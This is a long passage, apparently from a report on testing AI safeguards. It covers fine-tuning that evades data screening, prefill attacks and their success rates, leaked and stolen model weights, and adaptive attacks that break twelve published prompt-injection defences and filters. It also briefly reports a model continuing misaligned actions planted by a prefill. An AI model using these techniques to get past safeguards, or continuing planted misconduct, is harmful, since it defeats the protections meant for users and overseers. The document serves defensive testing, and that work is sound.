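OpenAI and Google haven't presented these withdrawals as safeguards. When a customer complained in LossFunctionary's thread *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API left out log-probabilities, Google replied that it had simplified the interface so that developers get a single best answer. A company that removes a feature for simplicity may bring it back if enough customers ask.

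### Training away refusals through a service

Fine-tuning access is more powerful than log-probabilities because it lets the attacker change the model rather than just find a better prompt. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The resulting model complied with most kinds of harmful request. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken refusals somewhat, so a customer could make the model less safe without intending to.

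Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, an API provider sees the training data before fine-tuning begins, so it has a chance to stop this. It can reject harmful examples, test the finished model, and filter the model's output. Ten openly harmful examples should be easy to catch, but results from 2025 suggest that a careful attacker can get past such screening.

Joshua Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that contained nothing openly harmful. Their attack success rate was 57% on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid them a bug bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

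Xander Davies and colleagues found a more basic problem with checking examples one at a time. In their attack, every training example and every later answer was harmless when read alone, yet the tuned model still passed on dangerous information. The attack worked through OpenAI's service and evaded a stricter monitor that the researchers had built, which caught other fine-tuning attacks. The researchers used it to get answers to multiple-choice questions, and choosing one of four options conveys only two bits of information, so getting a long set of instructions this way would be slow.

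Screening is still useful despite both results. It forces the attacker to do much more work than in 2023, and a provider can also look for patterns across a customer's whole dataset. But a tester can't assume that a fine-tuning service is safe just because it rejects harmful examples. The test has to include an adaptive attack on the screening, as a test of an output filter has to include an attack designed for it.

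### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning platform

In 2025 OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses. Tessl, a software company, quotes an OpenAI report from that year that compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one. In May 2026 OpenAI told customers that it would stop accepting training jobs on its self-serve platform, in stages:

| Date | Who can still start a training job |
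|---|---|
| From 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have fine-tuned a model before |
| From 2 July 2026 | Only those that have also used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| From 6 January 2027 | Nobody |

Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, among others. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will follow on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running for longer.

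OpenAI gives no reason for the wind-down in its published notice and doesn't describe it as a safety measure. A customer who quoted the company's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Tessl's article discusses the decision under a heading about frontier models reducing the need for fine-tuning. Either explanation would fit the limits OpenAI had already placed on fine-tuning. According to a developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, customers by then could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and, with a different training method, o4-mini. Both came out in April 2025 and were far behind OpenAI's best models.

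The wind-down has nevertheless made some attacks harder. Since May, an attacker can't open a new account and start fine-tuning. They need an existing customer's account, and since July that customer must also have used a fine-tuned model recently. If OpenAI bans the account, a replacement will be hard to find. Prompt attacks face less of an obstacle, since a cheap grey-market key may be enough.

The notice covers only OpenAI's own platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have sold fine-tuning of closed models through their clouds, including Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock, several Gemini models on Vertex AI and some of OpenAI's models on Azure. Each cloud decides which models can be fine-tuned and when. An attacker will use whichever service allows the most access, so a tester has to check every service that sells the model.

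### What a tester should assume about changing features

Testers should have at least the same access as customers to currently available features, including the ability to combine them. Logit bias and the log-probability of the top token each look harmless, and a tester who examined them separately could easily miss what they reveal together.

The tester should also try the features instead of relying on the documentation. In the customers' tests of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, one way of requesting log-probabilities produced a normal reply without them, while another way returned them. A tester who tried only the first way would have reported that the feature was gone. On three of the four models, asking for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error.

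Features that a provider has withdrawn still matter if older models keep them. An attacker could use log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 to develop a jailbreak and then try it on GPT-6.2, hoping that two models from the same company are similar enough for it to transfer. An open-weight model would also provide log-probabilities, but it may resemble the target less. The tester can include this transfer attack while the older model is available. After that, attackers can still use prompts they have already found, as well as fine-tuned models until their shutdown dates.

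A developer can't test every feature that a provider might add later, but it can record which features were available during the test and treat any addition as a reason to repeat it. This should include features that return. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models did not offer log-probabilities, but these returned with GPT-5.1, so a safety claim about the earlier models that relied on their absence would not have carried over to GPT-5.1.

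Giving testers a feature that customers lack makes more sense for log-probabilities than for fine-tuning. A customer can estimate a probability by sending the same request many times and counting the results, so log-probabilities, like a filter's scores, mostly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. Fine-tuning gives the tester a different model, which a customer without that access can't obtain by sending more prompts. A high attack success rate after fine-tuning is direct evidence about a service that offers fine-tuning, but for other services it is useful only if success through fine-tuning predicts success through prompts, which researchers have tested on open-weight models.

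## Prefilling, withdrawn for Claude and always possible with open weights

In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model itself. Anthropic offered prefilling to developers as a convenience until February 2026, when it dropped the feature from new Claude models. People who run an open-weight model themselves can always prefill, because they control all the text that the model continues.

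### Why the opening words matter

In symbols, a model normally draws token t of its answer given the request, x, and the earlier tokens of the answer, y:

yₜ ~ P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first k tokens, a₁ to aₖ, and the model starts choosing at token k + 1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, a₁, …, aₖ)

The calculation treats the attacker's tokens exactly like tokens the model wrote.

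Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that if refusal training does little beyond the first few tokens of the answer, an attacker who prefills those tokens avoids most of the protection. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of opening with an agreement and, once it has done so, a 90% chance of giving the harmful answer. Prefilling the agreement raises the attack's success rate from 0.09% to 90%.

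A developer can train the model to stop and refuse even after a bad start, which lowers the chance that it keeps complying. If that chance falls from 90% to 10%, so does the success rate of prefilling. A prefill test therefore measures how well a model recovers from a bad start. Tests with ordinary requests rarely show this because the model seldom starts to comply.

### What developers used it for, and why Anthropic stopped

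Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written before the removal, recommends prefilling for fixed output formats. If the answer already starts with an opening curly bracket, the model is likely to skip the polite introduction and write JSON, a data format that programs can read. Prefilling could also keep the model in character during role-play. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* adds that developers used it to resume interrupted answers and to get around unnecessary refusals. The last use works the same way as the attack.

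Anthropic ended support for prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, a change its *Claude Platform release notes* record on 5 February 2026. Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, doesn't support it either. These and later models return an error when a request ends with a partly written answer. Earlier models still accept prefills, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic lists among its current models.

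Anthropic says that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Its launch overview, *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, suggests alternatives but gives no reason for removing prefilling. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It doesn't say that this was why it removed the feature, but this concern seems likely to have played a part.

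Prefilling had also become harder to fit into the product. Anthropic never supported it with extended thinking, in which Claude writes its reasoning before the answer, and customers can't switch thinking off on Opus 5.5 and the Fable models.

### Fabricated conversations in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic removed only what it calls partial-turn prefill, in which the customer starts an answer and the model finishes it. Customers can still use full-turn prefill, in which they invent complete earlier answers, because a program using the API sends the conversation so far with every new message. An attacker can send a false history in which Claude has already helped with something harmful, then ask it to continue. Anthropic describes this technique as less powerful, presumably because the model still writes the opening of its next answer.

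For Opus 4.6, Anthropic measured susceptibility to full-turn prefill as part of an automated audit. The auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without refusal training, could write the user's messages, simulate tools, rewind the conversation and insert answers as if the target had written them. It ran each of about 770 scenario descriptions three times, and the same model scored the transcripts. Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to full-turn prefill, though less so than other models.

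The scores average over severity as well as frequency, so they aren't attack success rates. A model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party.

Anthropic also let the auditor use partial-turn prefill, which customers no longer had, because it was modestly useful for getting the model to describe itself. To keep this extra access from inflating the results, Anthropic told the scoring model that behaviour after a partial-turn prefill offered no opportunity for real misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the scores. It also told the auditor to use more full-turn prefill and less partial-turn prefill than in past audits.

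Two system cards from June 2026 report worse results. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but not its filters, "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue misaligned actions that the prefill presented as the model's own idea, and the UK AI Security Institute saw this in its tests too. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6, though the absolute rate remained low.

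Anthropic's summaries of these two results don't specify the kind of prefill. Anthropic had already told its auditor to favour full turns, so the results probably mostly reflect prefilled full turns, which customers can supply. If so, Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling isn't a good reason to dismiss them.

### Limits on editing around the reasoning

Anthropic later restricted another kind of editing, for a different reason. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's program sends back with the next message so that Claude can use them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, people could edit the part of the conversation before a block and get Claude to print the hidden reasoning as ordinary text. They could then use that text for distillation, which Fable 5's filters also target.

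The API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a reasoning block are the same as when Claude produced it. If they aren't, the request fails. Customers sometimes have good reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long one, so they can choose to have the API remove the affected reasoning and process the request without it instead.

The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Some of these models also can't read reasoning from an unrelated account, which makes it harder for a banned user to continue on a new account.

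| Models | Start the next answer | Invent earlier answers | Edit the text before saved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.6 | Yes, without extended thinking | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 4.6 models up to Fable 5 and Opus 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | Only with an older account |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

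These checks should do little to stop full-turn prefill. An invented answer needs no reasoning attached, so the API has no reasoning block to check. But the limits make account age part of the access level on four models. A tester who opens a new account to test Opus 5.5 has less access than a customer with an old account or a criminal who has bought one.

### Other services that still accept prefills

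Anthropic's decision doesn't bind other companies. In June 2026, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*) found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface. Struppek and colleagues also report that several providers' APIs support prefilling. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can offer prefilling, even if the model's developer would prefer they didn't.

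### Fifty open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the largest study of prefill attacks so far. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on the 179 requests in ClearHarm, the dataset that the STACK researchers also used. For each request, they produced five prefills with each of 23 strategies, most of them new, for a total of 115. A publicly available model without refusal training wrote most of the prefills, so an attacker wouldn't need much skill to do the same.

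The researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated tries. They gave two automated judges each response but not the prefill, and counted the response as a success only if both judges rated it strongly helpful to the attacker.

Some models failed when the same request was simply repeated, without any prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests this way, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Other models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, resisted repetition much better but failed once the researchers added prefills. With all 23 strategies available, the attack success rate approached 100% for nearly all the large recent models. Within most model families, larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones.

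Across six large models, a prefill that generically agreed to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, one that also named the subject of the request on 47.1%, and the best strategy on 73.7%. Even with full control over the opening, a tester who tried only the most obvious prefill would have badly underestimated the attack.

Reasoning models complicate the test because the attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the final answer. When their reasoning was prefilled, several models wrote detailed harmful instructions in the reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is right for open weights because the attacker can read everything the model writes. A judge given only the final answers would have missed them.

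OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking were among the hardest to attack:

| Attack | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Next Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 23 strategies, applied to the reasoning | 25% | 75% |
| Any of the 23 strategies, with the reasoning left empty | at least 99% | Not reported separately, because the model mostly reasoned anyway |
| Prefill tailored to the model | 92.2% | 54.8%, or 83.8% with the reasoning cut short |
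| Refusals removed from the weights, no prefill | 98.3% | 78.2% |

The same attacker who reached 25% on gpt-oss-120b could reach 99%, with the same access, by prefilling in a different place. A report that gave only the 25% figure would look fairly reassuring despite this.

Skipping the reasoning made the model less capable. It scored 96.2% on a set of mathematics problems without prefilling, and almost all the strategies lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The tailored prefill lowered it by only 4.8 points. Most of the harmful requests required recall more than reasoning, so the loss may matter more to an attacker who needs help with a difficult technical problem. Struppek and colleagues didn't test such requests or check whether the harmful answers were correct.

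The last row of the table compares prefilling with a more invasive attack, editing the weights to remove refusals. The success rates are similar, but the edited models had only five tries at each request, while the combined prefill strategies had 115. In an automated comparison of the best answers, the prefilled answer was judged better in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited model's answer was judged better in 92.2% of cases for Qwen3-Next Thinking. A tester with the weights should therefore try both attacks, since the more invasive one doesn't always produce the more useful answer.

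### Models that can tell

Some models can recognise when they didn't write text attributed to them, which affects what a prefill test measures. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's answer, let the model continue, and asked it whether anyone had inserted part of the answer.

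The rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the inserted text ranged from 9% for a complete invented answer earlier in the conversation to 35% for altered reasoning. It never mistook its own text for an insertion. With stronger prompting, it recognised 95% of the altered reasoning, so the lower figures understate what the model can do.

Recognising a prefill is different from resisting it. When the researchers supplied roughly the first 25 words of the answer, Opus 4.5 followed the prefill and then correctly said it hadn't written the text in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as inserted. Models also rarely mentioned alterations unprompted. Of 14 models simply asked to continue altered conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so.

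This matters fairly little for a test of misuse, as long as the tester writes prefills as well as an attacker would. An attacker's prefill is also text the model didn't write, so a model that resists it has a real defence. Carelessly prepared prefills can still distort the result. In one of the institute's tests, the software had added hidden formatting tags to some of the inserted messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written those messages.

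Prefilling is less reliable as a substitute for a jailbreak. A tester might prefill an agreement to find out what would happen if a prompt got the model to agree. But after a real jailbreak, the model would have written the agreement itself, in its own style. If a model resists text that doesn't look like its own, prefilling will succeed less often than the jailbreak would, even though it gives the tester more control. Wang and colleagues found that a model was less likely to recognise inserted text that imitated its own answers, so testers can reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

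The problem is worst in tests of whether a model would continue its own misconduct. The tester writes a history in which the model has already begun a harmful action, then watches what it does next. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said that such a history wasn't its own. The researchers had no real examples of similar misconduct by the model for comparison, so some of those denials may only reflect an unwillingness to admit bad behaviour. A model may decline to continue somebody else's misconduct and still continue its own, so a good result in such a test is weaker evidence than a bad one such as Mythos 5's.

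## Closed weights that got out, and how likely theft is

Anyone who got hold of Claude's weights could use everything Anthropic has withdrawn from its API, including prefilling. Whether testers of a closed model should plan for that depends on how likely the weights are to get out and what an attacker would gain from them.

### Two leaks by people with permission to hold the weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta sent the files to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted them on BitTorrent, a network whose users download files from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta's takedown notices could remove links to the files but not the copies people had already made.

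*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, classes the leak as accidental exposure. That fairly describes Meta's part, but whoever uploaded the files presumably did so on purpose.

By mid-March a programmer had released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and a Stanford team had trained the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. Stanford published its training data and code, so anyone with the leaked files could repeat the work. LLaMA had no refusal training to remove. Meta's main safeguard was choosing who received the files, and the leak removed that control. In July 2023 Meta let the public download a better model, Llama 2, and the leaked weights were then of little extra use to an attacker.

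The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was one of Mistral's older models and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. A watermark may help a company trace a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the files. Hobbyists soon converted the files into a format better suited to further training and combined the model with others.

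Neither leak required a break-in, because both companies had given complete copies to outsiders. A tester should therefore find out early whether any customer or partner runs the model on its own machines. The two cases are much weaker evidence about models that never leave the developer's servers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For those models, the usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024) that draws on interviews with more than 30 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It also sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

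| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; two independent layers of security |
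| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on frontier models being large. Copying a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work.

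RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also believed that standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL5 was still under development in 2026, when the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared.

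RAND's feasibility estimates are for a single operation, so they understate the risk to a company whose weights many groups want to steal. In the same way, the success rate of one jailbreak attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do.

### What the developers can stop in 2026

In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

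Anthropic similarly admits in its August 2026 risk report that its security is insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. After the newspaper's story, Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and needs government help. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection, but a tester can't tell from that statement which attackers those layers should stop.

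ProtoThema takes the rating to mean that the companies can withstand conventional attacks but not advanced espionage by states. That reading is a little generous if the companies are even slightly below SL3, because SL3 also covers attacks by crime syndicates and employees. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic is trying to improve its security by moving dozens of employees to that work, tightening the rules for using its development computers and delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks.

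### No confirmed theft, but some near misses

News coverage of model theft in 2026 contains no confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. ynet points out that the Financial Times story contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND notes that most operations by advanced hacking groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that victims and governments never reveal the vast majority of the most serious ones.

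Attackers got other kinds of access that year. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to find that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors could use a frontier model with some of its filters off, which no ordinary customer can do. A tester can simulate that access much more easily than a full theft.

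US agencies accused six China-based firms of copying the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). At the peak, over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or only about 850 per account, which a busy customer's program might also send.

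RAND and RUSI both count distillation as a way of stealing a model, but for a tester it is quite different from theft of the weights. Someone who distils a model has full access to the imitation but no access to the original's weights. They can practise attacks on the imitation, but they still have to get past the original's filters.

### The risk that testers add

White-box tests of closed models can make a leak more likely, because someone outside the company may need access to the weights. With support from Google, Hurel and colleagues studied this risk through three workshops and additional consultations, involving a total of 39 experts. They used the three access levels Charnock and colleagues proposed for evaluators, and rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm.

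| Evaluator's access | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Bypassing safeguards | Tampering with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | High | Not applicable |
| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means that the harm would be significantly harder to cause without that access; it isn't a probability. Queries get a medium rating for theft because they make distillation possible. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, partly because an intruder could keep altering the model after the evaluation has ended.

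Their proposed controls include secure hardware enclaves for access to the weights, environments that don't allow exports, and logins that expire automatically. Under such controls, an evaluator could run a gradient attack on the weights without taking a copy away. Meta's approved researchers, by contrast, received the weight files. A developer can also have its own staff run the attack while outsiders check the design and results. If testing an open-weight model would answer the question just as well, the developer doesn't need to risk the theft of a closed model's weights.

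### Products built on a public model

An attacker can get close to white-box access without stealing anything if the closed product was built from an open-weight model. Many companies fine-tune a public model on private data and sell access to the result. They keep the fine-tuned weights secret, but anyone can download the original model.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much having a public base model's weights helps an attacker jailbreak a product fine-tuned from it. The attacker knows which base model the product derives from but can't query the product while developing the attack. The researchers used GCG to find jailbreaks on several base models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Jailbreaks found on a product's own base model transferred significantly better than those found on unrelated models.

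The transfer success rate is the share of all jailbreaks tried that work on both the base model and the product. If 80 out of 100 work on the base model and 40 of those also work on the product, the rate is 40%, not 50%.

Tan and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use the base model's activations to pick out which jailbreaks will transfer. They used this to build a stronger attack and then a defence against it.

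This threat model is too mild in one respect, because most real attackers can buy access to the product and adjust their jailbreaks after seeing its replies. But it also requires the attacker to know which base model the company used, which the company may not disclose. The company's own tester does know, and should attack the base model with full access, then try the resulting jailbreaks on the finished product with its filters on. Mistral's leaked model would have needed this test even before the leak, because Mensch said the company had trained it from Llama 2.

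### Using an open-weight model instead

Many attackers don't need a particular company's model, because an open-weight model may be good enough for their task. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so for many criminals, waiting is far easier than breaking into a frontier developer.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by task. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The institute's estimate is for cyber tasks, so a developer worried about biological weapons would need a separate comparison.

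The lag between closed and open-weight models also limits how long stolen weights give an attacker an advantage in misuse. If open-weight models match a closed model's dangerous abilities six months after its release, a thief who takes the weights at five months gains about a month's head start. A state might still want the weights for commercial reasons or to study how the developer trained the model, but neither use would count as a failure of a safeguard against misuse.

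### What a thief leaves behind

A provider's filters don't protect stolen weights, because they are separate programs that a thief doesn't install. Stealing the filters as well would only let the thief practise getting past them before attacking the provider's own service.

The likelihood of theft matters for Claude Fable 5 because it shares its weights with Mythos 5, so someone who stole one would have the other. The tests of Fable's cybersecurity filters would be irrelevant to that person, as would account bans and later repairs to the filters.

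Refusal training remains in stolen weights, but the thief can prefill answers or train the refusals away. Running the model is also cheap compared with creating it. RAND put the cost of running a 2024 model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would still need suitable hardware and the details of the model's design, though they might be able to infer those details from the weights.

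### When to assume the attacker has the weights

Leaked weights belong in the threat model if an attacker the developer is worried about could plausibly get them and would gain a dangerous ability that no available open-weight model provides. RAND's levels help to judge whether theft is plausible, which it is if the attacker's class is above the security level the developer actually meets.

| Situation | Should the tester assume leaked weights? |
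|---|---|
| A novice attacks a model that exists only on the developer's servers | No |
| Insiders or crime syndicates are a concern, and security is below SL3 | Yes |
| Capable states are a concern, and security is at SL3 | Yes |
| Customers hold copies of the weights | Yes, at least for those customers and their staff |
| The weights are already on a public network, or the developer plans to publish them | Yes, for every attacker |
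| An open-weight model already provides the same dangerous ability | Usually not, since theft adds little |

A leak can suddenly give novices access to closed weights. A state that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself, but the LLaMA weights went directly from approved researchers to the general public. A developer should therefore repeat its assessment after any leak, even if it was right to leave stolen weights out of the original one.

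If the test is meant to cover stolen weights, attacking the filters again won't help, because a thief can run the model without them. The tester needs to find out what the model can do after a competent attacker has removed its refusals, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The developer should report that result separately from the success rate against the filtered service. If customers succeed on 5% of harmful requests and a thief on 95%, better filters can lower only the 5%. The chance that anyone ever reaches 95% depends on how well the weights are secured.

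## Twelve published defences attacked with three kinds of access

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences with methods that need different levels of access. They broke most of the defences about 90% of the time or more, and they used gradients on only one.

### Three attackers and four methods

Nasr and colleagues describe three attackers. The first has white-box access, the second can only query the model but sees the score of every possible token, and the third sees only the finished answer.

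All three attackers have plenty of computing power, because the test is meant to show whether a defence works at all. As in cryptography, a defence counts as secure only if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. One that a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can beat in 24 hours fails that standard, even if it would pass a one-hour test.

Every attack in the study repeats the same loop. It proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the best candidates and uses them to make better proposals. The four methods differ mainly in how they produce the proposals:

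- Gradient-based attacks use the weights to work out which changes to the text look promising. The team used GCG.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model without safety training writes an attempt, sees the answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions per request and trained the attacking model to write more of what scored well.
- Search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, for at most 800 queries.
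- People write attempts by hand. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The access each attack needs depends on how it scores its attempts. Reinforcement learning needs no gradients, but the team scored its attempts partly by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model is to produce a given text. Perplexity is calculated from log-probabilities, so a customer who sees only text couldn't run the attack as designed. The search attack used only the text of the answers and a rating from 1 to 10 by another model. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score.

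### What happened to each defence

Only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is the victim. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

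In the table, the earlier figure for Circuit Breakers comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), and the one for StruQ comes from *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025). The results for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | How it works | Claim, or result against fixed or earlier attacks | Access used in the new attack | New success rate |
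|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | Text output | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | Text output | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | Claimed to prevent harmful answers | Log-probabilities | 98% |
| RPO | As above | As above | Full weights | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the activations behind harmful answers | 2.5% with GCG | Log-probabilities | 100% |
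| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Near 0% by hand, about 60% with GCG | Log-probabilities | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 2% | Text output | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 15% | Text output and filter score | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | Text output and filter score | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | Text output and filter score | 71% |
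| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | Text output and filter score | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Almost no missed attacks | Log-probabilities | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 23% | Text output | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign's model, which has a defence of its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence barely helped there, even against fixed attacks.

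Success rates also depended heavily on the underlying model. Fixed attacks never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded on it 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

PIGuard stopped the most attacks of any filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's filter caused the same loss and stopped fewer attacks.

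Only the MELON tests separate the effect of knowing a defence's design from the effect of access. The attacker saw the same outputs in both tests, but knowing how MELON worked raised the success rate from 76% to 95%. For Data Sentinel, the attack's score included how readily the detector repeated its secret key. Anyone reproducing the attack would need that key, or their own copy of the detector with a key they had chosen.

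The search attack usually needed few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the median successful attack took 14 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. A provider would therefore be far less likely to notice this attack than GCG, which used 256,000.

### The attacker with gradients did no better

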